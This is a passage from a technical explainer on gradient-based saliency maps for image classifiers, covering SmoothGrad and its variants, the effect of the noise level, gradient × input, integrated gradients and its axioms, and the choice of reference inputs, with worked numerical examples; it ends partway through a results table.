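SmoothGrad has two settings, the strength of the noise and the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, or about 25 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. This produces visible grain, much stronger than the faint noise in their experiment on fluctuating derivatives. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of copies. In timings by Muzellec and colleagues, 100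 images took 0.78 seconds with the plain gradient and 46.6 seconds with SmoothGrad.

The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual inspection. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps computed from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, for 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. For images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also subtracted one class's map from the other's. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the two objects better than the other methods did.

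The SmoothGrad paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct map to compare with. This is a serious problem when people judge maps by eye, because a viewer who expects to see a gazelle will prefer a map that highlights the gazelle, whether or not the network used it. The paper also acknowledges that averaging may sharpen the maps for a reason other than the one it proposes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

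The recommended settings don't suit every data set. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) tried a range of noise levels on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and none produced a sharp map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains even at SmoothGrad's theoretical limit, and adapts the sampling to reduce that noise.

### The gradient of a smoothed model

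SmoothGrad has an exact mathematical meaning. Define a smoothed model whose score is the original model's average score over noisy copies of the input:

$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(x+\epsilon)\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Differentiating an average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives, so

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

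SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so its map approximates the plain gradient of a smoothed version of the model. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs until after the averaging. If absolute values are taken first, positive and negative fluctuations can no longer cancel.

The saturated function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, shows the difference. Its slope is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above, so the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. If we add noise of standard deviation 1 to $x = 2$, a sample falls below 1 when the noise is less than −1, which has probability about 0.16. The averaged gradient is therefore about 0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × 0 = 0.16.

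So averaging can detect a feature that the plain gradient misses because of saturation. But the averaged gradient of 0.16 isn't the feature's contribution to the score, and it depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it would be 0.02, and with 2 it would be 0.31. The smoothed model also has a different score at this point, about 0.92 instead of 1. With 50 samples, the sampling error is typically about 0.05.

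All of the 0.16 comes from samples that landed on the slope, a full unit away from the input being explained. Something similar may happen in image classifiers. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) found that noise of 10% to 20% moves images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and lowers accuracy significantly. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients near this boundary, where the probabilities change fastest. If so, SmoothGrad does more than remove small fluctuations around the original image.

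Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. For a function of one input, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S'(x+\epsilon)\big] \approx S'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}S'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}S^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

They point out that this is the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing. Expanding a Gaussian blur of $S'$ around a single point gives the same sum, so the result doesn't contradict the smoothing account.

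The series can also fail for ReLU networks. At $x = 2$, every derivative of $f$ is zero, so the series gives 0, but the true average is 0.16. The derivatives at one point contain no information about a corner some distance away. Seo and colleagues note that their theorem assumes a smooth function and argue that smooth functions can approximate real networks.

### Squares, variances and noisy weights

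Once one has gradients for 50 noisy copies, the mean is only one way to summarise them. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for copy $i$ and $\bar{g}$ the mean, with all operations applied to each pixel value separately. *SmoothGrad-Squared* averages the squares:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2.$$

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, which estimates the typical size of the gradient near the image, regardless of sign. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, report that it was the default in the public SmoothGrad code, although the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same name for the square of the average, $\bar{g}^2$. That version ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad, whereas averaging the squares can produce a different ranking.

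*VarGrad*, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) includes among its methods, takes the variance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i - \bar{g})^2.$$

It estimates how much the gradient changes around the image. Seo and colleagues proved that, for smooth functions, it doesn't depend on the gradient at the image itself. For low noise, the value for feature $i$ is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2,$$

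which involves only second derivatives. In a linear model VarGrad is therefore zero for every feature, however important the feature is.

The three quantities are connected, because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared is thus the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. For the function $f$ with noise of standard deviation 1, their expected values are:

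| Quantity | At x = −2, on the slope | At x = 2, on the flat part |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Square of SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| VarGrad | 0.00 | 0.13 |

VarGrad is almost zero on the slope, where the feature affects the score steadily, and larger on the flat part, where the nearby corner makes the gradient vary. This makes VarGrad hard to interpret as a measure of importance. But Hooker and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat a random ranking of pixels in removal tests, while ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

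*NoiseGrad*, by Bykov and colleagues, leaves the image alone and adds noise to the network. It multiplies every weight by a random number with a mean of 1, computes the gradient at the original image, repeats this with new random numbers, and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x S_c(x; W\cdot\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I).$$

This estimates the average gradient over a family of networks similar to the trained one. The researchers consider this family a rough approximation of the networks that are plausible given the training data.

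*NoiseGrad* sets the noise in the weights so that accuracy falls by about 5% of the gap between the original accuracy and chance. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%, so a network with 90% accuracy would fall to about 86%. Ten samples were enough in the paper's experiments. *FusionGrad* adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each.

Bykov and colleagues tested these methods by placing handwritten digits on randomly chosen photographs, so that the background carried no information about the digit. On a localisation score from 0 to 1, the plain gradient reached 0.73, SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad both reached 0.83, and FusionGrad reached 0.84. Averaging therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in localisation, whether the noise is added to the image or the weights. NoiseGrad's maps were more stable than SmoothGrad's when the input changed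 slightly.

### How the noise level selects frequencies

The choice of $\sigma$ affects more than a map's smoothness. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analysed its effect by treating the classifier's output as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how quickly the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how quickly a map alternates across the image.

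Such a wave can be written as $a\sin(kx)$, where $a$ is its height and $k$ its frequency. Its derivative is $ak\cos(kx)$, so differentiation multiplies the height by $k$. A wave too small to matter for the score can therefore dominate the gradient if its frequency is high enough, as did the ripple from the previous section, which had a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000.

Averaging over Gaussian noise has the opposite effect. It multiplies a wave by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. With a standard deviation of just 0.001, the ripple disappears. Together, the two operations multiply each wave by

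$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Differentiation and averaging over noise together act as a *band-pass filter*. Differentiation weakens slow waves relative to fast ones, averaging weakens the fast ones, and the map emphasises the waves in between. The combined factor is largest at frequency $k = 1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the frequency that the map emphasises most.

Changing the noise level can therefore reverse the ranking of the same pixels. Suppose a score is $\sin(x_1) + 0.2\sin(20x_2)$ and the input is $(0, 0)$. The score varies widely but slowly with the first feature, and slightly but rapidly with the second.

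| Noise level σ | SmoothGrad for x₁ | SmoothGrad for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

At a noise level of 0.05 the second feature is more important, and at 0.1 the first is. Both results are correct, because each is the gradient of a different smoothed model. Adjusting the noise until the map looks sensible therefore means choosing which smoothed model to explain.

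Mehrpanah and colleagues' result about contradictory maps is for SmoothGrad-Squared, and they show ResNet-50 maps that vary widely with the noise level. But their band-pass formula is only a rough guide for this method, because squared slopes can't cancel. Under heavy noise, the squared slope of the wave $a\sin(kx)$ averages about $a^2k^2/2$, however fast the wave is. SmoothGrad removes the ripple, but SmoothGrad-Squared would keep it, with a value of about 50.

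They propose two ways to avoid choosing the noise level by eye. One picks the level at which the filter best matches the classifier's own frequencies. They stress that this level is optimal only in that it extracts the most information, which a person may or may not consider relevant. The other, *SpectralLens*, averages the squared gradients over many noise levels, so it doesn't depend on a single level, but the user still has to choose how much weight each level gets.

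A companion map shows the noise level at which each pixel's value peaks. In two examples, values on an animal's nose and eye peaked at higher noise levels than those on the rest of its head. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network treats the nose and eye as more stable features.

### Networks with smoothed ReLUs

If sharp corners in the network cause the noise, removing them should give clean maps without any averaging. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested this by training networks with a smoothed ReLU called *softplus*:

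$$\mathrm{softplus}(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta t}\big).$$

The softplus is almost a ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and its corner becomes a gentler bend as $\beta$ shrinks. Its derivative, $1/(1+e^{-\beta t})$, rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the mask in the backward pass, which is 0 or 1 for a ReLU, becomes a number in between. With $\beta = 0.9$, a unit passes back 29% of the signal when its input is −1 and 71% when its input is 1.

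To compare the maps, the researchers defined the *expected frequency*. They split a map into spatial frequencies, computed the share $P(\omega)$ of its power at each frequency $\omega$, and took the average:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,P(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

Expected frequency is high for a grainy map and low for a smooth one. One experiment compared otherwise identical networks with different activation functions, trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with ten random starts for each data set. On average, the expected frequency of the plain gradient rose as the activation function became sharper. It was lower for softplus networks than for ReLU networks in all four cases.

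This is good evidence that the activation function causes part of the noise. It also supports the view that the noise accurately describes the network, since a network with sharper transitions has a noisier gradient. But it doesn't show that the network uses these transitions to tell one class from another. The researchers also prove, under assumptions about the images and the network, that the high-frequency part of the gradient map reflects how sharply the network's output changes.

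They go on to ask what averaging does to the explanation of the original network. If $f$ is the original model and $\tilde{f}$ is the smoother model that a method implicitly explains, the *explanation gap* is

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde{f}(x)\rVert^2\,dx.$$

For the plain gradient the gap is zero, because $\tilde{f}$ is $f$ itself. For SmoothGrad, $\tilde{f}$ is the Gaussian-smoothed model. Since many other methods don't define $\tilde{f}$ explicitly, the researchers measured the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map instead. Their results, in units of one ten-thousandth, were:

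| Network | EF, plain gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | Gap (change in EF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, softplus (β = 0.9) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16, a vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The first two networks were trained on Imagenette, and the other two are standard ImageNet classifiers. The softplus network's plain gradient is smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network removes almost nothing more. SmoothGrad also changes the expected frequency very little on the vision transformer.

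The change in expected frequency is a weak substitute for the gap itself, because two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels. Integrated gradients computes quite a different quantity from the plain gradient, yet its change on the ReLU network was only 0.007. Even the true gap measures only how far a method is from the derivative, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a map highlights what the prediction depends on.

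Smoothing the activation function also means training a new network, and that network's clean map doesn't explain a ReLU network already in use. The researchers stopped training at a chosen accuracy on each data set to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show whether smooth networks can match the best accuracy of ReLU networks. Smilkov and colleagues also got smoother plain maps by adding noise to the training images, and *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found clearer maps in networks trained to resist adversarial changes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the gates of an existing network only while computing the explanation, which avoids retraining and repeated sampling.

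### What averaging gains and what it misreports

Averaging makes a map depend less on accidental details of one image. Two photographs that look the same and get the same prediction should have similar maps, and SmoothGrad makes this more likely. Averaging can also give weight to a feature whose plain gradient is zero because of saturation, if the noise is strong enough to move the input into the region where the score changes.

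The drawback is that the map now describes the network's average behaviour over a neighbourhood of the image, not its behaviour at the image itself. At the recommended noise levels, that neighbourhood includes many images that the network classifies differently. A bright pixel in a SmoothGrad map may have no effect on the score when it changes slightly in the original image, and a dark one may have a strong effect. A SmoothGrad map published without its noise level is incomplete, because the noise level determines the size of the neighbourhood.

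Losing fine detail may be harmless when someone only wants to find the broad region a classifier responds to, but it is a greater risk when they are checking the classifier for hidden faults. If the classifier relies on a faint pattern of single pixels, the added noise can hide that pattern in every copy of the image, and the averaged map may then show a clean outline of the object instead.

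## How do gradient × input and integrated gradients turn sensitivity into contribution?

The simplest way to get from sensitivity to contribution is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature. This is *gradient × input*:

$$R_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The two-input network from the first section had a gradient of (−1, 3) at the input (2, 1), so gradient × input gives (−2, 3). These two numbers add up to the network's score, 1.

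*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. A model predicts the capital after ten years as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients show that an extra dollar adds more in the second investment, $10 compared with $1.05. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, most of it from the first. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions, $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second.

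In a nonlinear network, the product is only an estimate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order approximation of how the score would change if the feature were set to zero. In the two-input network, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −2, a drop of 3, as the product predicts. Setting $x_1$ to 0 raises the score by 1, from 1 to 2, but the product predicts a rise of 2. The prediction is wrong because one ReLU switches off and another switches on as $x_1$ falls.

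### When the products add up to the score

The sum in the example is exact because the network has no biases. If someone doubles the input of such a ReLU network, every weighted sum doubles, every ReLU stays on or off as before, and the score doubles too. In general $S(kx) = k\,S(x)$ for any positive $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = S(x).$$

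Biases break this, because they don't double with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat each bias $b_j$ as one more input and get

$$S(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j}.$$

Gradient × input covers only the first sum. For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the first sum is 0, and the whole score of 1 comes from a bias. The missing part can also be large in practice. Batch normalisation subtracts running averages, which act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found a discrepancy of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

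Srinivas and Fleuret proposed FullGrad, which adds the bias terms of the convolutional layers to the map. Wang and colleagues point out that the practical version no longer accounts for the whole score, because it drops the biases of the fully connected layers and resizes the maps.

Another problem with gradient × input is that a feature with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If black is stored as 0, a network could recognise a panda by its black ears and the map would still leave the ears dark. If the images are shifted so that 0 means mid-grey, mid-grey pixels get an attribution of 0 instead. Multiplying by the input also copies detail from the photograph into the map. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness of these maps comes from the image itself.

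Multiplying by the input doesn't help with saturation either, because the product is still zero when the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the short patterns GATA and CAGATG, but gradient × input missed GATA.

### Adding up the gradient along a path

Gradient × input multiplies the slope at the actual input by the whole change from zero. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the average slope over that change instead.

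Choose a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The point reached after a fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the score $F$ is the integral of its rate of change along the way:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The chain rule splits this rate of change into one term per feature. Each feature moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, so

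$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integrated gradient of feature $i$ is the $i$-th term of this sum, so the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the reference input. This property is called *completeness*. It still holds when ReLUs put corners in the function, because the function only has to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

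For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, take 0 as the reference input and 2 as the input. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path between them and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the distance of 2 to give an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the score. The plain gradient and gradient × input both give 0 because the slope at the input is 0.

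In the two-input network with a reference input of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (−2, 3), the same as gradient × input. Without biases, every point on a straight line from zero activates the same ReLUs, so the gradient is constant along the path. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that the two methods agree for all such networks. They suggest removing the biases before training so that one backward pass gives integrated gradients exactly, and report that removing them reduces accuracy surprisingly little.

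For other networks one has to approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$(x_i - x_i')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the function $f$ above, 10 steps give 0.8 and 100 steps give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two scores, and using more steps if they don't match. This check is useful, but it can miss errors in different features that cancel in the sum.

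### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients by listing properties that an attribution method should have. They took this approach because they couldn't find an experiment that distinguished a faulty attribution from a faulty model. For example, removing the highlighted pixels may lower the score because the network has never seen an image with missing pixels.

The table shows which of these properties hold in general, following a comparison by Hesse and colleagues. The plain gradient and gradient × input satisfy the same properties.

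| Axiom | Requirement | Plain gradient and gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one feature differs from the reference input and the scores differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions | Yes | Yes |
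| Linearity | The attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the score minus the score at the reference input | No | Yes |
| Symmetry preservation | Two features that play the same role in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the reference input, get equal attributions | Yes | Yes |

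The plain gradient fails completeness and sensitivity (a), the two axioms that compare the input with a reference input, as expected of a derivative at a single point. Completeness implies sensitivity (a) because if only one feature differs from the reference, that feature must receive the whole difference in score.

Implementation invariance rules out DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input backwards through the layers, but it rules out few methods that use true gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad also satisfies it.

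Any path from the reference input to the input, not just the straight line, gives a complete attribution. Such *path methods* also satisfy the axioms of linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b). A theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide a project's cost among its users, shows that only path methods satisfy all four. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

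However, averages over several paths can preserve symmetry too. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, and averages the resulting changes in score over every possible order. It can disagree with integrated gradients. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the reference input is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the straight line between the two inputs. Shapley–Shubik assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They prefer the straight line partly because it takes less computation, since the number of possible orders for the pixels of an image is astronomical.

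### What completeness guarantees

Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up to the right total. This matters when people use the score as a number rather than only to pick a label, as an insurer does when a model estimates premiums. It also makes it meaningful to say what share of the score a feature contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

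The same work uncovered a fault in a related network. Several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although their neighbours differed. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so the network treated these atoms alike. This is better evidence for the method than a convincing heatmap, because the attributions led the researchers to a fault they could confirm by other means.

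But completeness is a single equation, and an image has thousands of pixels. Dividing the score difference equally among all pixels would satisfy it too. The two-input network shows how much freedom remains even for path methods, with the input fixed at (2, 1):

| Reference input | Path | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Change x₂ first, then x₁ | −1 | 2 | 1 |
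| (1, 1) | Straight line | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three rows are complete. The sum in the last row is −1 because the score at (1, 1) is 2.

Attributions that sum to the correct total also don't necessarily predict the effect of removing a few features. For the earlier network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients with a zero reference input assigns 0.5 to each input, but setting only one of them to zero leaves the score unchanged.

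Ancona and colleagues generalised this to *sensitivity-n*, which requires the attributions for every group of $n$ features to sum to the change in the score when all $n$ are set to zero. Completeness with a zero reference input is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. They proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients and the other methods they compared can satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear. Otherwise, at least two features have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and one number per feature can't represent that difference.

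They then measured how close the methods come by removing 100 random groups of features at each group size and correlating the summed attributions with the actual changes in the score. Removing features one at a time gave the best attributions for small groups, which is what that method measures directly. Integrated gradients did better for large groups. On Inception v3, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

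Complete attributions also don't show which feature the score is most sensitive to at the given input. Srinivas and Fleuret constructed a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero reference input, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking changes even though the score is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at both points. They call this counter-intuitive, and prove that no saliency map can be complete and also depend only on the local linear function. Both attributions could still be right as measures of contribution, though not of sensitivity. Most of the path from zero to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger coefficient, so $x_2$ did contribute more of the score at that point.

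### Choosing a reference input

The main weakness of integrated gradients is that the attributions depend on a reference input that someone has to choose. In the table above, moving the reference input from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reduces the attribution of $x_2$ from 3 to 0. Any feature whose value equals its reference value gets an attribution of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole score. They add that the reference input should also contain no signal. A tiny designed change can give a photograph of a microscope a zero score for "elephant", but attributions measured against that photograph would partly describe the microscope. For images they suggest a black image. For text they set the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, to zero. No real text corresponds to this input, but training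 tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

A black reference input may not represent missing information, though, because a black image is also a possible photograph. Ancona and colleagues point out that nothing distinguishes a pixel that is really black from one that is black because its information is missing. With a black reference input, integrated gradients gives the panda's black ears no contribution, just as gradient × input did. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, real training examples and a blurred copy of the image. The choice changes what the result shows. A blurred reference input shows what the fine detail added to the score, while an average image shows what makes this image unusual.

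### Shifting the inputs without changing the predictions

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tested how much attributions depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding. The researchers trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0.

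The second network needed no training. A first-layer unit computes $w^\top x + b$. If a constant $m$ is added to every input, replacing the bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift:

$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b.$$

Everything after that sum is identical. The two networks have the same weights, the same plain gradients and the same output for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should be identical too, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

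Gradient × input fails this test. It always gives zero attribution to pixels whose value is 0, which are the black background under the first encoding and the white strokes under the second, so the two maps highlight different parts of the same digit. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input also fails, because that input is a black image for one network and a white image for the other.

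Integrated gradients passed the test with a black reference input. The researchers defined black as the smallest pixel value in the data, so it moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. But when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to match, the pattern appeared in the attributions for every reference input they tried, including black. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that forces a misleading map.

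This objection is decisive against gradient × input, which has no reference input to adjust, but less damaging to integrated gradients. Adding the same shift to the reference input as to the images leaves the differences $x_i - x_i'$ and all the gradients along the path unchanged, so the attributions stay the same. In the checkerboard case, the right reference input would be the checkerboard itself, since that is how a black image looks under the new encoding. So integrated gradients works if the reference input is chosen by its meaning in the data rather than by a number such as zero. That is easy for digits on a black background, but much harder for data where nobody can say what "absent" looks like.

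Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, doesn't solve the problem. Kindermans and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to each method and found that the method passed or failed just as it had without SmoothGrad.

### Many reference inputs, or none in the input space

One reply is to avoid relying on a single reference input. *Expected gradients*, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages integrated gradients over reference inputs drawn from the training data. It doesn't need a separate integral for each one. The computer draws a random training example $x'$ and a random fraction $\alpha$, computes one gradient at the point between, and averages over many such draws:

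$$\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Black pixels can now get credit, because most training images aren't black in the same places. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states a modified form of completeness, in which the attributions sum to the score minus the average score of the reference inputs. For the saturated function $f$ at $x = 2$, with reference inputs 0 and 2 equally likely, the score is 1 and the average reference score is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5.

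Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, but typically by only about 2%. Both methods differed far more from the plain gradient. On a measure that keeps the features with the most positive attributions and replaces each of the others with its mean, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, the plain gradient 0.10 and a random ranking 0.03. This suggests that comparing with some reference input matters much more than averaging over many reference inputs.

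Expected gradients still requires someone to choose which data to draw baselines from. A medical scan will get different attributions when compared with scans of healthy patients than when compared with scans of all patients. Either choice is easier to defend than a black image because it corresponds to a question a doctor might ask.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than as a particular input. Starting from the original image, the method changes the pixels in small steps so that the predicted probabilities move towards this uniform prediction along the shortest route under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It then integrates the gradients of the logit along the sequence of images. Completeness holds relative to the final image, even if its prediction isn't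 quite uniform. Across six ImageNet classifiers, the method showed its clearest gain on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was only competitive on other measures.

With the uniform prediction, the user doesn't have to choose an image, but the warning about the elephant and the microscope may apply here too. Small, deliberately designed changes can make a classifier's prediction undecided while the object stays clearly visible. FRInGe includes terms that favour smooth changes, which should make this less likely, but they don't guarantee that an image with an undecided prediction is empty.

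### How noise builds up along the path

The path also affects how noisy the map is. In the GoogLeNet test described earlier, the scores of most images levelled off once they reached about a fifth of full brightness. The score therefore hardly changes along most of the straight line from black to the photograph.

On such a plateau, the pixels' contributions must sum to nearly zero, but individual contributions can still be large. If one pixel's contribution rises by 5 and another's falls by 5, the total stays correct and both pixels look important. Gradients fluctuate from point to point, and averaging along the path removes only some of this noise. The rest builds up in the map, and a completeness check can't detect it.

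Some methods try to avoid this problem by changing the path. *Guided integrated gradients* adapts the path to the model. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the path as moving first along features with small derivatives, which helps it avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. *Blur integrated gradients* replaces the fade from black with a sequence from heavily blurred to sharp, so the intermediate images are blurred rather than dim. Both are path methods and remain complete, but a path that depends on the model is harder to interpret. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object that avoiding large gradients also discards useful information.

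Their own method, *entropy-regularised integrated gradients* (ERIG), keeps the straight line and changes how each step's credit is divided:

1. Move one step along the path and record the change in the score, $\delta f$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ at that point and square each entry.
3. Turn the squares into weights that sum to 1, using a softmax with a temperature $\tau$.
4. Give each feature its weight times $\delta f$, and add up the results over all steps.

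The weight of feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}.$$

On a plateau $\delta f$ is close to zero, so no feature gets much credit, however erratic the gradient is. The weights come from maximising entropy, which keeps them as equal as possible while still favouring features with large gradients. Raising the temperature spreads the credit more evenly instead of concentrating it on a few features.

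Myana and colleagues tested ERIG on 11 networks, six with ImageNet images and five with photographs of pets. All path methods used 200 steps and a black reference input, and the temperature was 3. Compared with the next-best method, ERIG was about equal at ranking pixels (ahead by 0.44% on average on ImageNet), about 24% better at locating the object and about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image. The results for one network, ResNet101, were:

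| Method | Confidence as top pixels are revealed (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
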